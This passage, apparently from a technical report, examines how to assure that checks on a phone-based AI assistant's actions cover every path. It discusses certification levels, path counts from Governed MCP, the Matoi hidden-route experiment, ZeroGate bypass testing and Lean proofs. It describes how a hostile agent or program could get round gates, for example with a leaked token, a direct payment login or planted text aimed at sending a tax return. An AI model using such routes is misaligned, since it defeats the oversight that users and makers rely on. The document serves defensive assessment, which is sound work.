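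Moving the key to a remote module protects it from being copied, but the request to use it still starts on the phone. If malware could imitate the user's approval, the module might sign for the wrong person even though the key was never copied. The wallet provider therefore needs a sound way to authenticate the user, and certification has to cover the whole wallet as well as the module.

The wallet is the better of the two precedents for Das's highest level, because it has to resist a strong attacker and be backed by outside evidence. But it doesn't require control of every path on the phone. It protects a key and the act of proving identity, and the service that receives the proof can reject a forgery. Most of an agent's messages, recordings and file transfers have no recipient that would reject a forgery.

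### No agreed scale for agents

No established certification scheme appears to grade how well a phone controls an agent's actions. The levels above apply to computer systems, components, payments or identity. A maker could have an agent's checks evaluated under the Common Criteria, but it would first have to write its own statement of which effects those checks control, since no protection profile for phone agents seems to exist.

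The contents of the September version of Das's draft include no section that defines assurance levels. Das allows for "partial deployment profiles" on older systems and says that some existing paths may be unsuitable unless a phone maker can bring them under equivalent control. That concession is sensible, but it doesn't specify which paths a maker may leave open at which level. As a result, the exception for new hardware is nearly circular, because hardware may be necessary at the level that requires proof about every path, and that level is identified only by this requirement.

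The claim would be testable if it named an existing assurance level. A laboratory could evaluate the requirement "No payment from this wallet without a matching approval, against a high-potential attacker", and meeting it might well not require new chips. "No disclosure of any file by any route, against the same attacker" would make the whole phone part of the target of evaluation, and present hardware would probably fail.

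The table lists each level's requirements. The last column is an inference from those requirements and from what existing phones can enforce, and is not stated in any of the schemes.

| Level | Paths that need control | Attacker | Evidence | New phone hardware needed to control an agent? (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 criteria, C2 | Those to a chosen set of resources | A user who tries obvious flaws | Tests and a description of the design | No |
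| 1985 criteria, B2 | All those open to outside programs | Any program outside the trusted computing base | Policy model, explanation of why bypass is impossible, search for storage channels | Only if existing controllers cannot separate the critical parts |
| 1985 criteria, B3 | As B2, through a small and testable base | As B2 | As B2, plus a match between design and implementation, including firmware | Probably, on phones that cannot isolate the modem or provide a trusted display |
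| 1985 criteria, A1 | As B3 | As B3 | Formal specification and formal search for covert channels | As B3, unless the existing chip is too complex to specify |
| Common Criteria, EAL2 | All those around the declared functions | Basic | Architectural argument, tests and vulnerability analysis | No, if the declared function is narrow |
| Common Criteria, EAL7 | As EAL2 | High | Formal models, detailed design evidence and minimally complex internals | Probably for a whole phone, not necessarily for one component |
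| NIAP phone profile with the optional modem requirement | From radio processors to the main processor's resources | Basic | The maker's description, with no dedicated test | No, since Motorola claims it on existing phones |
| SESIP level 5, as held by pKVM | Those around the hypervisor's own protections | High | Laboratory evaluation including AVA_VAN.5 | No, on phones that support pKVM |
| EU payment rules | Those that could misuse the payer's authentication | Not graded | Documented measures, with regular testing and audit | No, because the bank can refuse the payment |
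| EU identity wallet, "high" | Those that could copy, alter or misuse the means of identification | High | Certification of the wallet and its key-protecting hardware | No, if that hardware is outside the phone |

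## How can an assessor check that no path was missed?

Certification schemes let a phone maker choose which functions to declare, so someone still has to check that the maker's list of paths is complete. An assessor can prove that a path exists by using it, but no number of failed attempts proves that there isn't another one. The assessor can only build the fullest list possible, test everything on it and make the maker state what it leaves out. For an agent on a phone, this takes five steps:

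1. **Declare the protected effects and the attacker.** Nobody can test "the assistant is secure". An assessor can test "an attacker who plants text cannot make the assistant send Tax Return.pdf to someone the user hasn't approved".
2. **List every component and credential that can produce each effect.** The components range from apps down to the modem, and the credentials include any login to the user's cloud storage.
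3. **Place a check on each path.** If a path has no check, record why it doesn't need one.
4. **Try each path with its check running, then with the check stopped.**
5. **Repeat the work after updates.** A new login, tool or setting can also open a path.

The assessor stops the check because a permitted message looks the same whether or not the check examined it. If the message still goes out while the check is off, its path does not depend on the check.

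### The Governed MCP count

In *Governed MCP*, Son (2026) published a count of this kind and then had to correct it. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way for agents to call tools. Son built a gateway that checks these calls inside the kernel of Anima OS, an experimental operating system for PCs. Many existing checks run inside the agent's own program, where a hostile agent can skip them, replace their code or change their result from "refuse" to "allow". An agent in Anima OS's sandbox cannot access the gateway's memory, so it cannot do any of these things unless the sandbox fails.

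The first version of the paper, from April 2026, claimed 123 paths, all of them mediated. Son withdrew that claim in a July revision, after a new count found 59 paths, of which 43 were mediated. A program running inside Anima OS made the new count by going through three kinds of entry point:

| Entry points | Total | Checked | Unchecked, no governed resource reached | Unchecked, governed resource reached |
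|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions open to sandboxed agents | 18 | 15 | 3 | 0 |
| Tools offered through MCP | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| System calls, which programs use to ask the kernel for something | 21 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Total | 59 | 43 | 10 | 6 |

Judging by their names, the six open system calls store and fetch data, and send and receive messages. Son plans to add checks to them. Agents inside the sandbox cannot make system calls, so the missing checks should matter only for software running outside it.

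The count puts coverage at 73%, or 88% excluding the ten paths that reach no governed resource. The names of the six open paths are more useful than either percentage, because an attacker who can make system calls needs only one open path.

An assessor should also examine the choice to leave out the ten. Five of them only read information, which Son treats as needing no decision from the gateway. *ZeroGate* is stricter about reading, because a read can disclose data or trigger a service that has hidden effects. On a phone, a function that only reads the user's messages would still need a check.

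#### What the count leaves out

The counting program used dry runs for the 20 tools, asking the gateway for a decision on each tool without running it. A dry run shows that the gateway can decide, but not that a real call has to wait for the decision. To show that calls have to wait, Son relies mainly on the structure of the code. The function that calls a tool directly is hidden from agents, and the only version open to them runs the check first. A separate set of tests makes calls through the gateway and compares the results with the gateway's counters. These tests also check that the gateway refuses calls when the language model it uses to judge them is unavailable.

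The count comes from one boot of one desktop computer. It covers only calls in which the agent waits for a reply, and it leaves out kernel flaws, hardware tampering, timing leaks, and data that agents share through memory. It also assumes that the compiler enforcing the sandbox works correctly, although researchers have found bugs in such compilers that let programs escape. A similar count on a phone would stop at the operating system and miss anything the modem can do by itself.

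A bad action can still get through a path that has a check. In a test with 101 tool calls that Son wrote and labelled, the gateway allowed 7 of the 37 dangerous calls and blocked 9 of the 64 harmless ones. An assessor therefore needs separate figures for how many paths have a check and how often the check is right.

### When the list itself is wrong

Son's program could count only the entry points on its list. An experiment in *Matoi* tested what happens when a system has a route missing from such a list.

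The experiment used a small document service built from running programs. A gateway received requests, workers took them from a queue, and final components made the changes. A change could add a new version of a document, give someone access to it, or queue a notification. In a sound configuration, the final component checked the permission and made the change in one indivisible step.

The experiment compared three ways of placing checks:

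- only at the final components;
- at the final components, the gateway and the workers;
- at the smallest set of places that an algorithm considered sufficient.

All three used the same list of components and routes. In one of the eight configurations, the list was presented as complete but omitted a program that could write directly to a database. A separate program, given the real routes, evaluated the results. Each configuration ran 45 times, under conditions that included withdrawn permissions and duplicate requests.

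| Configurations | Runs | Runs accepted as fully covered | Unauthorised changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three with sound checks and a complete list | 135 | 135 | 0 |
| Four with a visible fault or gap | 180 | 0 | 180 |
| One with a hidden route and a falsely complete list | 45 | 45 | 45 |

The 180 unauthorised changes in the middle row happened because the experiment deliberately ran configurations that the placement methods had rejected. The last row is more worrying because all three methods accepted the false list, and the hidden program made an unauthorised change in every run.

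Extra checks could not make up for an incorrect list of routes, because they could not cover a route that nobody had listed. In the sound configurations, checking at every stage took 291 checks and checking only at the final components took 117, with no unauthorised changes either way.

The experiment also shows why a harmless result is weak evidence of control. Across the flawed configurations, 294 changes lacked the record that a working check creates, but only 225 were unauthorised, because an uncontrolled program sometimes made a change that happened to comply with the rules.

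The 45 failures in *Matoi* show that a method for placing checks can work as designed and still certify a system with a path left open. They repeat one invented situation, so they don't measure how often real lists are wrong. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and its author wrote both the scenarios and the programs that judged them.

### Trying to get around the check

An assessor can look for missed paths by starting from the effects that happened. *ZeroGate*, by the same author, advises comparing the listed paths with the records of both the check and the destination. For the tax return, the assessor would compare the mail provider's record of sent messages with the approvals given on the phone. A message with no matching approval points to a path missing from the list or a faulty check. The comparison needs records from every possible destination, and it can reveal only paths that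 someone used during the test.

The assessor therefore also has to attack the system. *ZeroGate* recommends calling the destination directly from the agent's real environment, with the agent's real credentials. On a phone, this means trying to upload the tax return from the assistant's own process, using any password or signed-in session the assistant can reach, because a clean test account might lack the saved login that makes the attack work.

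The assessor should then stop the check and test whether any other component can still perform the action. On a phone, such components might include a background process, the share menu or code that retries a failed message. An emergency route around the check can be legitimate if it has its own authentication, a limited scope and a record of each use.

Phone makers may first run a new check in an observation mode, which records what the check would have blocked but lets everything through. This can reveal missing paths and badly described actions without disrupting users. It cannot show that the check blocks anything, so *ZeroGate* recommends labelling such checks clearly and leaving uncovered routes out of any coverage claim. If testing reveals a bypass that nobody can explain, the rollout should stop until someone has investigated it.

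#### Tests that can fail

An assessor also needs to know that the tests would detect a missing safeguard. One way to check is to remove a safeguard and rerun the tests. In *ZeroGate*'s own evaluation, the complete policy allowed none of the 1,360 requests that it should have refused. A version that didn't compare the exact action allowed 140 of them, and a version that didn't check whether its information was current allowed 240. The author also wrote the expected answers, so these results show that the tests can detect those two omissions but not that they cover every important case.

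If 3,000 randomly chosen requests produce no bypass, an assessor can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 requests of that kind would get through. This result is little help in judging the risk from an attacker, who looks for a request that works and then repeats it.

The research version of *ZeroGate* does not meet its own standard for complete mediation. A hostile program that obtained the access token could bypass the gate, because the receiving service relies on a receipt that the caller supplies. A deployed version would have to keep the token away from the agent or let the service verify the gate's decision independently.

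### What tests cannot show on a phone

#### Closed firmware

An assessor can send inputs to a modem and measure what it transmits, but without the firmware's code, the results cover only the inputs tested. A modem might behave correctly in every test and still contain a flaw like those in Samsung's modems. The assessor would need the mobile operator's records or radio-monitoring equipment to detect a message that the modem sent by itself.

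Even with the source code, the assessor would need evidence that the firmware on the phone was built from it. Without that evidence, the claim must either rely on isolating the modem or exclude hostile firmware.

#### Undocumented hardware

An assessor can roughly estimate how many paths are missing by having two teams list them independently. Suppose one team finds 40 paths, the other finds 36, and 30 appear on both lists. If the teams worked independently and every path was equally easy to find, the estimated total is 40 × 36 ÷ 30, or 48. The teams have found 46 different paths between them, so about two are missing.

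The estimate is too low when both teams miss the same paths, as they probably would with undocumented hardware such as the registers used against Kaspersky's iPhones. The chip's designer could search the design files for such features, but an outside laboratory usually has to rely on what the designer tells it.

#### Changes after certification

A certificate covers only the version and settings that the laboratory examined, so it may no longer apply after an update or a change of settings. Repeating a full evaluation after every change would be slow, and delaying a security fix to keep a certificate current could leave users exposed to a known flaw. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest recording which parts of a safety argument depend on which conditions, so that it is clear what to review after a change. A modem update would require a review of the argument that the modem cannot reach the file,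 while a new version of the messaging app would require a review of the argument about that app's final check. The maker could install the fix at once, run the automated path tests and suspend any claim whose evidence no longer applies. This saves work only if the record of dependencies is complete.

### What a machine-checked proof covers

A proof can cover every possible agent, including ones that nobody has tested. Ciliberto and colleagues, whose system requires a proof for each action, proved that the system as a whole always keeps the agreed contract, even when the agent is hostile. Their proofs are in Lean 4, a language that lets a computer check each step.

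The computer checks that the conclusion follows from the definitions and assumptions. It does not check that a particular phone satisfies them. One assumption is isolation, which Ciliberto and colleagues break down into two conditions that must hold while an operation is running:

- the agent's own steps do not change the operation, the protected records or the outside world;
- anything the other programs can do to these, they could also do if the agent took no steps.

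Together, these conditions mean that the agent cannot add a new outcome while the operation runs. The proof then only has to cover the operations the agent requests through the check, regardless of how the agent thinks.

Suppose a contract limits an agent's spending to €2,000, but the agent also has its own payment login. If it pays €500 directly, the protected ledger doesn't record the payment and still shows the full budget, so the check may approve another €2,000. The proof is valid, but only for a system in which the agent cannot pay directly.

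One possible repair is to widen the model to include everything the agent might do without the check, but Ciliberto and colleagues show why this can make the system useless. If the agent could break the contract at any time during an operation, no request could be proved safe and the check would refuse them all. Someone therefore has to establish isolation in the real system, which on a phone again means listing paths, testing them and examining firmware.

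The main guarantee in *From Intent to Execution Grant* has the same dependence, although its argument is a proof sketch that no computer has checked. If every protected action has to use up a valid approval, then every protected action that takes effect had one. In each of 100 accompanying test runs, exactly one of 32 simultaneous attempts to use a single approval succeeded. This is good evidence that the gate prevents double use, but the tests do not check for routes that avoid the gate. Even the proposal's highest conformance level does not rule out such a route.

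Ciliberto and colleagues recommend stating whether each assumption is proved, assigned to a named party, backed by measures that reduce the risk, or accepted as a risk. For the tax return, a developer might prove that the messaging app compares the file and recipient before sending. The phone maker could take responsibility for keeping mail passwords away from the assistant, test paths to reduce the risk of missing one, and accept the risk of hostile modem firmware.

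### A model claim for the tax return

*From Intent to Execution Grant* leaves several conditions to whoever deploys the system, including complete mediation, exclusive control over the authority to act, protection of credentials, and correct behaviour by the *effector*, the component that carries out the action. A phone maker's claim should therefore name the protected effect, the effectors, the trusted parts and keys, the paths it excludes and the gaps that remain.

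The hypothetical example below assumes a phone on which the assistant receives only a reference to the tax return, and the mail or messaging app attaches the file.

| Part of the claim | What the phone maker would state |
|---|---|
| Effect | On the named phone model and software version, the assistant cannot send Tax Return.pdf to a recipient the user has not approved. |
| Attacker | The attacker can plant text that the assistant reads, but does not control the operating system, any firmware or an accessory. |
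| Effectors | Only the named mail and messaging apps can attach the file at the assistant's request. Each compares the final file and recipient with the approval before encrypting or sending anything. |
| Trusted parts | The claim depends on the kernel, drivers and system services, both apps, the approval screen and the sandbox around the assistant. |
| Keys and logins | Secure hardware holds the key that signs approvals and requires a fingerprint or face each time. The assistant cannot use the user's mail, messaging or cloud-storage logins, including sessions open in a browser. |
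| Excluded paths | The claim does not cover a compromised operating system, hostile firmware, USB or Bluetooth accessories, USB debugging, or copies of the file on other devices. |
| Remaining gaps | The user may approve the wrong recipient. No outside assessor has inspected the modem's firmware, and the list of paths may be incomplete. |
| Evidence | With each check stopped, the file did not leave by any listed path. During the tests, the destinations' records showed no transfer without an approval. |
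| Expiry | A change to a trusted part, or to the assistant's tools or logins, suspends the claim until someone repeats the affected tests. |

The claim also stops being true if the user asks the assistant to summarise the tax return, because the assistant then has to read it. If the maker shortened the claim to "the assistant cannot leak your tax return", it would be false.
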